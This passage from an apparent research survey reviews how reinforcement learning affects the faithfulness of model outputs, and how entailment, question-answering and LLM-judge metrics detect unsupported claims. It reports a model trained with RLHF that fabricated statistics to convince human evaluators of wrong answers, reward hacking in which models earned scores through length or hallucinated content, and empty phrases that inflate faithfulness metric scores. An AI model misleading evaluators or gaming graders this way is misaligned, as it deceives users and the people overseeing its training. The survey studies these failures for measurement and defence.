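Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a task that does have a source. The model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. Human evaluators then had three minutes, with access to the passage, to decide which option was correct. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted.

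| Reward model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely improved, so the training had mostly made its wrong answers more convincing, partly through invented evidence. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

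But the model had also fabricated evidence before training. Wen and colleagues report that the earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones were more persuasive. They based this comparison on examples and evaluators' comments, and did not measure whether fabrication became more frequent.

Other researchers later inspected the code and found that the reward models had never received the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The generator received only the beginning of the passage, which in more than 86% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, inventing plausible evidence was one of the few ways to earn more reward.

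The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the generator reason before answering. This time accuracy rose above 70% as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but again cut the generator's passage and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage clearly helped the model answer correctly, but the new model or prompts were enough to stop the decline even without it.

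The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in training, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Some real graders do work without the source, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to training in which both the generator and the grader have the full source.

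### Retrieved evidence, summaries and clinical notes

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how training changed the support for a model's claims. The model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, searched medical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then wrote a cited summary of the evidence and a final answer. The researchers first trained it to imitate examples filtered for faithfulness, then trained it with GRPO, using different rewards. GPT-5.5 judged whether each claim had a citation that supported it.

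| Training | Correct answers | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Imitation, then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Imitation, then reward that also checks the evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% |

When training rewarded only correct answers, the share of claims without a supporting citation almost doubled. An uncited claim is not necessarily an unsupported addition, because the retrieved documents may still support it. But ratings of factual support also fell, from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5. This decline was not visible in the average of five quality ratings, which rose from 3.42 to 3.65.

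This increase isn't reward hacking as defined above, because the reward depended only on the final answer, and deleting an unsupported claim from the evidence summary would not have lowered it. Chen and colleagues think the model learned to answer from memory and add a justification afterwards. When they replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by 5 points, compared with 17 points for the version whose reward checked the evidence.

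A reward that doesn't depend on whether claims are supported can therefore increase unsupported claims without favoring them. A developer can't fix this by removing a bonus for detail, because the reward has none.

Two other studies found similar problems when the reward depended on the answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested small reasoning models on open-book question answering, where the model has a text to consult. Rewarding only the final answer made the reasoning behind correct answers less faithful.

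*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) used prompts that contained a written moderation policy. During training, models produced plausible justifications for the correct label, even when the policy did not support them. The paper calls agreement with the policy "factuality", though agreement with a source is usually called faithfulness.

At least one summarization study reports that a grader gave high scores to summaries with unsupported content. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to summarize recordings, using scores from a larger "teacher" model. Some outputs scored highly despite containing hallucinations or repeated phrases, which the paper describes as reward hacking. These scores don't show that the grader rewarded the hallucinations themselves, because the rest of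 each summary may have been good. To fix the problem, the researchers added a final stage of preference training, using DPO on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of summaries.

Preference training doesn't always make outputs less faithful. When a summarizer of Reddit posts was trained on human preferences, its entailment score, an automatic estimate of how well the source supports a text, did not fall. Training on preferences about faithfulness can reduce unsupported content. *TrueBrief* (2026) used DPO to make small models' summaries more faithful, but the gain depended heavily on the quality of the preference data. The best results came from high-quality data with examples of both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

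*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) creates preference data without human annotators. A model turns the record of a hospital stay into discharge instructions, then revises its draft using an automatic hallucination detector. DPO treats the revision as preferred and the draft as rejected. If the detector misses an unsupported statement, the revision may keep it, in which case training on the pair won't teach the model to leave it out.

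### Giving the grader the source

If graders reward additions because they can't check them, giving the graders the source should help. In an early test that used images as the source, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about pictures. They asked crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, collected about 10,000 of these comparisons, and trained a reward model on them. The reward model received the image but sometimes failed to detect content that the image did not support.

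The researchers then also gave the reward model written information about the image, usually five human captions, so it could compare text with text. They added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. In the table, higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| Training | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
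| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Reward model with the image | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Reward model with image and captions, plus penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Training with the image alone improved general quality but left the hallucination score unchanged. Sun and colleagues explain that the model had learned to earn reward by giving longer answers rather than more accurate ones. The score improved when the researchers added captions and penalties, but they added both at once, so the captions' own contribution is unclear. The hallucination benchmark also has only 96 questions.

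The model still added unsupported content with this grader. One of the paper's examples of a helpful answer is about a photo with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The reference answer identifies the place only as an airport in Houston. The trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and wrote that the sign identified it. Houston has another large airport, so the slogan doesn't support that name.

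These results agree with the finding that many graders do little better than chance at comparing answers even when they have the relevant text. A developer can train a grader specifically for this. *HARPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a reward model to detect hallucinations, on summaries and document-based answers from the RAGTruth dataset.

During training, *MedAgent-R1* uses an entailment model to estimate whether the documents cited for each claim support it. If even one claim scores too low, the output loses all credit for a correct answer and receives a penalty. In the earlier toy model, this corresponds to checking every claim and setting a high penalty *b*.

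When Chen and colleagues removed the loss-of-credit rule but kept the separate reward and penalty for support, the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. Giving the grader the source therefore isn't enough if an output can still earn most of its reward with unsupported claims.

A model that does its own searching may also get around the check, for example by retrieving many documents and citing several for each claim, which makes it more likely that one of them appears to support the claim. Chen and colleagues discouraged this with a small penalty for each search, although removing the penalty raised the share only to 5.8%. They also warn that the entailment model can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats.

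## Entailment-based metrics

A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that takes two texts and gives probabilities for three labels: the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "Repairs will take about two months" contradicts the bridge notice, while "The bridge was built in 1962" is neutral because the notice doesn't mention the bridge's age.

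An entailment-based metric measures faithfulness by the probability that the source entails a sentence. A neutral sentence should score as low as a contradiction, so in principle the metric can detect unsupported additions whether or not they are true. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 faithfulness metrics, also counts unsupported additions as unfaithful even if they are true.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

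Most of the data for training NLI models consists of pairs of single sentences, and the resulting models can fail on longer texts. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example in which an NLI model compared a whole document with a three-sentence summary. It estimated a 91% probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. Their method, also called SummaC, compares sentences instead:

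1. Split the source and the output into sentences.
2. For every pair, use an NLI model to estimate the probability that the source sentence entails the output sentence.
3. For each output sentence, keep only the highest probability, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these values to get a score for the whole output.

In symbols, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

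where E_ij is the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j, and N is the number of sentences in the output. For Output B, the bridge summary with the added sentence, the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Source sentence | B1: bridge closed on Monday | B2: repairs take two weeks | B3: built in 1962, 40,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on Monday | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
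| Repairs will take two weeks | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Buses are using North Road | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Highest** | **0.95** | **0.95** | **0.05** |

Output B averages 0.65, compared with 0.95 for Output A, which lacks the last sentence. The addition lowers the average noticeably in a short summary, but less as the output grows. If Output B had nine supported sentences and the same addition, its average would be 0.86. A model could therefore reduce the effect of its additions on the score by copying more of the source.

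Taking the minimum of the sentence scores instead of the average avoids this. Output B scores 0.05 no matter how many supported sentences surround the addition. But a single classifier error can then make a faithful summary fail. If the NLI model wrongly rejected 5% of supported sentences, independently of one another, a faithful summary of three sentences would have a 14% chance of failing, and one of ten sentences would have a 40% chance.

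Laban and colleagues tested both options on six datasets of summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of consistent summaries that the metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The average did better overall, scoring 72.1% against 68.8% for the minimum, but balanced accuracy doesn't measure which option catches more additions.

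The third step also has a weakness, because a sentence passes if even one source sentence appears to support it. Articles in one test set averaged 33 sentences. At that length, if an NLI model gave falsely high scores to 1% of unrelated pairs, again independently, an unsupported sentence would have a 28% chance of passing. Laban and colleagues also built a version that uses every source sentence's score instead of only the highest, with weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. It scored 74.4%.

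Comparing single sentences can also make a faithful output look unfaithful. The notice's sentence "Repairs will take about two weeks" doesn't name the bridge, so the faithful output "Repairs to the Harbour Bridge will take about two weeks" follows only from two of the notice's sentences together. Laban and colleagues compared summaries with blocks of two source sentences, but accuracy stayed almost the same (74.7%).

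### From FactCC to MiniCheck

Before SummaC, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced FactCC, a classifier trained to compare a summary sentence with a whole article. Classifiers trained on existing NLI data did little better than chance at this task, and the researchers had no large set of labeled summaries for training, so they made artificial examples. They took sentences from news articles and paraphrased some to get correct examples. To get incorrect ones, they negated sentences or swapped names, numbers and pronouns. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on a set they had labeled by hand.

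The swapped names and numbers came from the same article, so this training data contained distorted facts but hardly any new ones like "The bridge was built in 1962". This may partly explain why FactCC did poorly on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labeled, where additions were very common. Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 57.6% on those summaries, compared with 75.9% on FactCC's own test set. Gehrmann and colleagues also cite research showing that detectors trained on artificial errors are hard to transfer to real ones.

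SummaC showed that ordinary NLI models could work as faithfulness metrics if they compared texts sentence by sentence. *TRUE* then found that a large enough model could compare the whole source with the whole output instead. It tested metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters, used this way, scored 81.5 out of 100, and SummaC scored 81.4. Combining the two with a question-answering metric raised the score to 86.0, so the methods made partly different mistakes. All three did worse when the source was longer than about 200 tokens.

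*TRUE* also found errors in the human labels, which is a reason not to expect perfect scores from the metrics. The label was wrong for 35 of 80 texts on which all three metrics disagreed with it, compared with 10 of 100 texts sampled at random.

AlignScore, a metric from 2023, compares each output sentence with passages of about 350 tokens, so the evidence can span several source sentences. Like SummaC, it keeps the highest score for each output sentence and averages these scores. Its training set contains 4.7 million examples from seven types of language task, including paraphrasing and question answering.

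AlignScore was more accurate than earlier metrics but could misjudge sentences with small changes to names and numbers. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, show that it gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", and that removing the comma from "2,000 ft" lowered a correct sentence's score from 0.98 to 0.02. If the metric scored a summary by its lowest-scoring sentence, the missing comma would make the entire summary fail. They cleaned the training data, used about a tenth of it and added examples with altered names and numbers. Average AUC on four benchmarks rose from 79.6 to 83.1.

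*MiniCheck* (2024) addressed sentences that contain several facts. A metric may give "The bridge, built in 1962, closed on Monday" a high score because the source strongly supports the closure, even if the date is unsupported. For MiniCheck's training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences read together. Removing one of these sentences left the claim unsupported. These examples are closer to unsupported additions than FactCC's swaps are, because the claim stays plausible and the source merely lacks the evidence for it.

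The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, which has become a standard benchmark. It originally combined ten datasets of sentences, mostly written by language models, with human labels for whether a document supported them. Average balanced accuracy shows the progress:

| Checker | Unit of comparison | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC (average version) | Sentence with sentence | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | Sentence with passage | 70.4% |
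| MiniCheck (largest version) | Sentence with document | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | Sentence with document | 75.3% |

SummaC's version with learned weights had been the better one on older summaries but scored only 62.1% here. MiniCheck came close to GPT-4's score, and running it on the whole benchmark cost $0.24 instead of $107. Splitting sentences further into separate facts did not consistently help. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points but lowered the largest MiniCheck's score by 1.4.

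GPT-4 served here as an LLM judge with access to the source. LLM judges need no special training data and can handle long sources, but they aren't always the best choice. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing amounts of factual error to answers and found that LLM judges' scores generally tracked the errors less closely than other methods' scores did. One method, which combined a language model (Gemma 3 12B) with NLI, had a correlation of −0.82 between the amount of error and the score.

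### Scores that rise without better support

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show what a metric responds to. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested what drives the scores of SummaC (with learned weights), AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (another trained checker), GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, and QuestEval, a question-answering metric.

They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shared with its source, how many of its words were new and how much shorter it was. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right about it and hard if the network was confidently wrong. Hard cases could include additions made up of words from the source and faithful paraphrases in entirely new words.

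Every metric did worse on the hard cases than on the easy ones. SummaC's performance declined sharply, while that of UniEval, MiniCheck and the LLM judge declined less. This suggests that the metrics depend partly on the same surface features as the network, although mislabeled summaries probably account for some of the drop. Such summaries are likely to end up among the hard cases, because a correct prediction on them counts as an error.

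Next, Ramprasad and Wallace compared real corrections with edits that shouldn't matter. They took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then minimally corrected. They also had a GPT-4 model make edits to the uncorrected summaries that were meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms or reordering sentences. A good metric should score the corrected summary higher than the original and the rewritten one about the same as the original.

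Only the LLM judge did this consistently. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were often too sensitive to harmless rewording, and scores from MiniCheck and UniEval often fell when a sentence expressed the same meaning with a negation. The researchers did not check every rewrite, so a few may have introduced real errors.

In one of these tests, the model added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary. The errors remained, but the scores of the four trained metrics rose, in many cases by at least as much as after a real correction. Averaging sentence scores can produce this effect. For example, adding "Buses are using North Road", which scores 0.95, raises Output B's average from 0.65 to about 0.73, even though the invented date and traffic figure are still there.

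Added text can raise a score without containing any information. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote sentences that asserted consistency, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the original summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. This was often more than the gain from replacing a small summarizer with a model like GPT-4.

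The paper's individual examples, which its authors selected for effect, show two ways this can happen:

| Metric | Original claim | Empty phrase alone | Claim with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

MiniCheck's combined score is almost exactly the average of its two separate scores, so its problem is that it accepts the empty phrase. AlignScore's combined score is well above the average of its separate scores, 0.63, so the phrase seems to have raised the unsupported claim's own score. Changing how AlignScore combines sentences might not be enough to fix this.

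Such phrases are unusual in real summaries, and the metrics were arguably never meant to handle them. The phrases matter more if the metric serves as a reward, because training would then favor whatever raises the score. They had little effect on the LLM judge.

### When the judge already knows the answer

Using altered Wikipedia articles from the ConflictBank dataset, Ramprasad and Wallace found a different weakness in the LLM judge. The dataset pairs each factual claim with a false version and an article rewritten to support the false version. If an altered article places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a summary that places it in Rome is faithful but false, while one that places it in Paris is true but unsupported.

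The researchers had GPT-4o-mini score both kinds of summary against both kinds of article, and counted how often it gave the unsupported summary the higher score:

| Article | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | False | 0.2% |
| Altered | False | True | 3.1% |

The average gap between supported and unsupported summaries was also significantly smaller for the altered articles. The judge's prior knowledge evidently affected its scores, even though it was instructed to assess consistency with the article.

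This matters for true additions because they too are unsupported but agree with what the judge has learned. When a summary expands "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", a judge familiar with European politics may accept the title without finding it in the article. It is more likely to reject an invented title. The score then partly measures factuality, and a model that learned to add well-known facts could become less faithful with little effect on its score.

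The 3.1% rate is low, but it can't be used to estimate how many true additions a judge would miss. ConflictBank's altered articles explicitly contradict the true summary, which gives the judge a reason to reject it. The source doesn't mention an ordinary addition at all, so there is no contradiction for the judge to detect.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It collected ten language models' summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed, and annotators marked the hallucinations. They labeled a hallucination "benign" if the article didn't contain it but world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it and readers would find it acceptable. They labeled other clear hallucinations "unwanted" and disputed cases "questionable".

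Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, later used these summaries to test FaithJudge, an LLM judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini. It flagged most of the unwanted hallucinations but fewer than half of the benign ones:

| Worst label in the summary | Number of summaries | Flagged as inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
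| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| None (consistent) | 203 | 13% |

FaithJudge's prompt included annotated examples, some labeled benign, which may have made the judge more lenient. If the task is to stay within the source, a judge like this would miss most of the additions that are true. Even when asked to put benign cases in a separate category, it put only 10 of the 84 there and called 51 consistent.

### Accuracy of current detectors

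LLM-AggreFact now has an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and scores have risen slowly. *HalluGuard* (2025) listed the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at 77.6%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that the best published average by November 2026 was 79.51%, from their own system of the same name. They report 79.45% for nimble-v4-max, a negligible difference. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages about 78%, only three points above GPT-4's 2024 result.

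Most of the current top systems are "decision models", which answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines two such models with a general-purpose model and accepts a contradiction only if two of the three agree.

Balanced accuracy does not show the share of unsupported claims that a checker catches, which is the number most relevant to unsupported additions. Hobbs and Hinson report this share for GauntletScore and for one of its decision models used alone. The table includes five of the eleven datasets.

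| Dataset | Unsupported claims | Caught by the decision model | Caught by GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries of several sentences) | 57 | 37% | 58% |
| TofuEval-MediaS (interview summaries) | 172 | 47% | 58% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 731 | 51% | 60% |
| AggreFact-XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 273 | 75% | 85% |
| RAGTruth (summaries and answers from documents) | 1,269 | 79% | 91% |
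| Average of all eleven | | 67% | 77% |

The decision model has a balanced accuracy of almost 78%, close to the best published results, but on average it accepts a third of unsupported claims. Its balanced accuracy is still that high because it accepts 89% of supported claims, compared with 82% for GauntletScore.

Both systems did worst on AggreFact-CNN, whose summaries are mostly correct but may contain one wrong detail. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 of these summaries that the decision model had misjudged, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time. On XSum, where there is only one sentence to check, both systems caught far more errors. This fits the problem with averaging, in which correct sentences hide a wrong one. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, and AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported summaries.

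A higher catch rate also brings more false alarms, especially when unsupported claims are rare. In RAGTruth, about 8% of claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught about 1,150 of them but also rejected about 2,280 supported claims, so roughly two out of three of its alarms were false. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of an addition, but a developer can still compare the alarm rate over time to see whether additions are becoming more common.

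False alarms also complicate leaderboards that use a detector to rank generators. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. GauntletScore wrongly rejected 15% of the supported claims in RAGTruth. If a leaderboard's detector has a similar error rate, some of the hallucinations it counts will be faithful text.

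Few results separate additions from contradictions. *MiniCheck* notes that contradictions were rare in the ten original LLM-AggreFact datasets, so the catch rates there should mostly describe claims that lack support in the source. AggreFact-CNN may be an exception. The errors there that GauntletScore caught and the decision model missed were mostly swapped sides or wrong times and quantities. Only some were clear additions, such as a writer the article never named. FaithBench's annotators distinguished contradictions from false additions, but Bao and colleagues scored the detectors on all unwanted and questionable cases together.

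Detectors did much worse on FaithBench than on LLM-AggreFact, because Bao and colleagues chose difficult summaries for it. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the 12 detectors they tested, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. Tamber and colleagues tested newer models and made the task clearer by leaving out the benign and questionable cases, but the best ordinary detector still reached only 69%.

FaithJudge scored 84% on the same cases. Its prompt contained nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the hallucinations. This is a large improvement, but it requires human annotations for every source article. A developer could prepare them for a fixed set of test articles, but not for each new document a model summarizes.

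Tamber and colleagues also compared detectors on FaithBench and three easier datasets. GPT-4o did best, averaging 77% when it judged whole summaries. Small detectors generally did better when a language model first split the summaries into claims. This raised the average for AlignScore's larger version from 58% to 65%. GPT-4o did slightly worse on separate claims than on whole summaries, although the researchers used different prompts for the two.

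All these metrics check whether the source supports an output's content, and none penalizes omissions. The summary "A bridge closed" would get a nearly perfect score for the bridge notice. The benchmark FACTS Grounding uses several LLM judges to test whether models' answers are supported by a long document. It therefore also disqualifies answers that don't fulfill the user's request, even if the document supports everything in them. It is now one of four benchmarks in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which keeps some of its prompts private so that developers can't tailor their models to them.

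## Question-answering metrics

An entailment model can label a sentence as supported because its main point is, even if a date in it isn't. Question-answering metrics check smaller pieces of text by turning the details of one text into questions, looking for the answers in the other text, and comparing the two sets of answers. One of the earliest for summaries was QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*.

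Most of these metrics follow five steps:

1. Choose names and noun phrases in the output as expected answers, such as "1962".
2. Generate a question for each one ("When was the bridge built?").
3. Have a question-answering model answer the question from the output, and discard the question if the model doesn't return the expected answer.
4. Have the model answer the remaining questions from the source.
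5. Score how well each answer matches the expected one, and average the scores.

### Questions from the output and from the source

The same steps also work in the other direction, with questions generated from the source and answered from the output. The table shows both directions for Output B, the bridge summary with the added sentence. A real metric would generate more questions.

| Questions from | Question | Answer in Output B | Answer in the source |
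|---|---|---|---|
| Output B | When did the bridge close? | Monday | Monday |
| Output B | How long will repairs take? | About two weeks | About two weeks |
| Output B | When was the bridge built? | 1962 | None |
| Output B | How many vehicles does it carry a day? | 40,000 | None |
| Source | When did the bridge close? | Monday | Monday |
| Source | What did inspectors find? | A cracked beam | A cracked beam |
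| Source | How long will repairs take? | About two weeks | About two weeks |
| Source | Which road are buses using? | None | North Road |

Output B scores 0.5 on the questions from its own text, which expose both additions. It scores 0.75 on the questions from the source, which expose only the missing bus route. Output A, which lacks the added sentence, would also score 0.75 on the source questions, so a metric that used only those questions would give the two outputs the same score.

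*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared the two directions by correlating each half of its metric with human ratings of news summaries. Scores based on questions from the summary correlated better with consistency (0.47, against 0.31 for questions from the source). Scores based on questions from the source correlated better with relevance, which is how well the summary selects important information (0.38 against 0.22).

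QuestEval combines the two halves with a harmonic mean, which can hide additions. If every question counts equally, Output B gets 0.5 for the questions from the output, 0.75 for those from the source, and 0.6 overall. As with averaged entailment scores, adding "Buses are using North Road" would raise the overall score, here to 0.75. The half based on the output is more useful alone for detecting additions.

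*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) seems to favor the opposite direction, drawing questions from the source. It compared FEQA, which uses questions from the summary, with SummaQA, which blanks out words in the source and tests whether a model can fill them in from the summary. SummaQA was more robust across types of text. On 250 model-written XSum summaries, FEQA's scores had almost no correlation with the number of errors (0.04), while SummaQA's correlation had the right sign but was weak (about −0.1). The two metrics also differ in how they form questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

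### Five metrics compared

QAGS, FEQA, QuestEval, Q² and QAFactEval all make questions from the output, and QuestEval also makes them from the source. If the answering model finds no answer in the source, the question earns no credit. The metrics differ more in how they write questions and match answers:

| Metric | How it writes questions | How it matches answers | Reported agreement with people |
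|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Generator trained on questions about news | Word overlap | Correlation 0.55 (CNN/DailyMail), 0.17 (XSum) |
| FEQA | Rewrites a statement as a question | Word overlap | Correlation 0.32 (CNN/DailyMail), 0.26 (XSum) |
| QuestEval | Generator used on both texts | Word overlap for questions from the output | Correlation 0.42 (CNN/DailyMail), 0.29 (XSum) |
| Q² | Generator used on chatbot replies | Entailment model | 77.3% accuracy |
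| QAFactEval | Long questions close to the summary's wording | Learned similarity score | 77.8% balanced accuracy |

CNN/DailyMail is a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences. The correlations can't be used to rank the metrics, because each study used different summaries and ratings. For XSum, Wang and colleagues added the reference summary to the article before testing QAGS, because the article often lacked first names and other facts. An addition that matched the reference therefore counted as supported.

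In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) trained their question generator on pairs such as "Sally was born in 1958" and "When was Sally born?" Because this conversion needs little paraphrasing, they expected the generator to work on many kinds of text. In the same study, an ordinary entailment model's scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings.

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to chatbots that reply using a passage from Wikipedia. The metric ignores questions about "I" or "you", since a reply can include opinions and small talk. If no valid question remains, it uses an entailment model to compare the whole reply with the passage. Q² classified 77.3% of replies correctly, compared with 65.3% for the entailment model alone.

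Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested which parts of the pipeline matter by changing one at a time. They used the six datasets from Laban's SummaC study, with some labels in one of them revised:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full metric | 77.5% |
| Expected answers limited to names | 66.4% |
| Weakest question generator | 67.0% |
| Word overlap for matching answers | 71.7% |
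| Model must answer even if the source has no answer | 72.1% |
| Weakest answering model | 75.7% |

These results come from validation data. On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8% and QuestEval reached 68.2%. Changing the answering model made little difference, although every version kept the same separate check for whether a question had an answer.

QAFactEval's advantage was smaller where additions were common. On the XSum summaries that Maynez's team labeled, its balanced accuracy was only 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for QuestEval. QuestEval's scores correlated more strongly with the human labels there, at 0.45 compared with 0.29 for QAFactEval.

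### Failures at each step

A question-answering metric can miss an addition that no question covers. In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) found that about 26% of the incorrect words in summaries lay outside names and noun phrases, and many of these were verbs and prepositions. The metric never checks those words directly, though questions about nearby phrases may still reveal the errors.

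Experiments with planted errors show a similar weakness. When Gabriel and colleagues put three wrong names or similar items into XSum reference summaries, FEQA's average score fell from 27.9 to 15.8. Three errors of other kinds lowered it only to 26.1.

Filtering removes more questions. According to Kamoi and colleagues, QAFactEval discards the questions for about 30% of the phrases it selects. QuestEval loses fewer than 5% of its phrases this way because it writes several questions for each. If the only question about 1962 is badly worded, the date may never affect the score.

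The answering model can also guess, so the option to decline a question matters. Suppose a summary adds that the council approved the repairs on Monday. The source doesn't say when the council approved them, but a model that has to answer "When did the council approve the repairs?" might choose "Monday", the day the bridge closed. The answers would then match, and the addition would pass.

In the Q² study, the answering model found no answer for 55% to 62% of the questions generated from inconsistent replies, but also for 10% to 15% of those from consistent ones. A missing answer is therefore useful evidence of an addition, but not proof. Scialom and colleagues tried to improve this step by training their answering model on questions paired with unrelated paragraphs. That raised QuestEval's correlation with human ratings on XSum from 0.29 to 0.30.

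Most of the older answering models can only copy words from the text, so they can't answer "1962" if the notice doesn't contain it. A language model that writes its own answers might give the bridge's opening year from memory, which would make a true addition look supported. This would resemble the prior knowledge effect that Ramprasad and Wallace found in an LLM judge.

Correct answers may also fail to match. Word overlap gives "two weeks" a score of 0.8 against "about two weeks", but "a fortnight" gets zero. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's question-answer pairs and found that overlap penalized correct answers in 16% of cases. Q² handles differences such as "LA" and "Los Angeles" by checking whether one answer entails the other.

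Wang and colleagues examined 400 of QAGS's questions about XSum summaries, which shows how often several of these steps fail:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Question makes no sense | 8.75% |
| Wrong answer from the summary | 1.75% |
| Wrong answer from the article | 32.5% |
| Correct answers that don't match | 8% |

These errors compound and mostly cause false alarms. A supported detail passes only if the question, the answer from the source and the comparison are all correct. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently, about 27% of supported details would fail. An unsupported detail usually fails even when the answering model makes a mistake, because a wrong answer rarely matches the expected one. But if a developer lowers the passing score to avoid rejecting faithful outputs, more unsupported details will pass too.

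### Finding the wrong words

Kamoi and colleagues found that failed questions often point to the wrong part of a summary, even though developers of these metrics often present the questions as an explanation of the score. In the bridge example, the failed question about 1962 does point directly to the date.

They tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on two datasets, GD21 and CLIFF, in which people had marked the incorrect words. They compared these metrics with a simple rule that flags any content word missing from the source, and with DAE, an entailment model that checks the grammatical relations between words. The table gives F1 scores for finding incorrect phrases, where 1 is perfect. It includes only phrases that both question-answering metrics evaluated.

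| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-word rule | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Both metrics did worse than the missing-word rule on all three sets, even though they were competitive at judging whole summaries on two of them. DAE was trained on other labeled XSum summaries, which may have helped it on XSum, but the missing-word rule needed no training.

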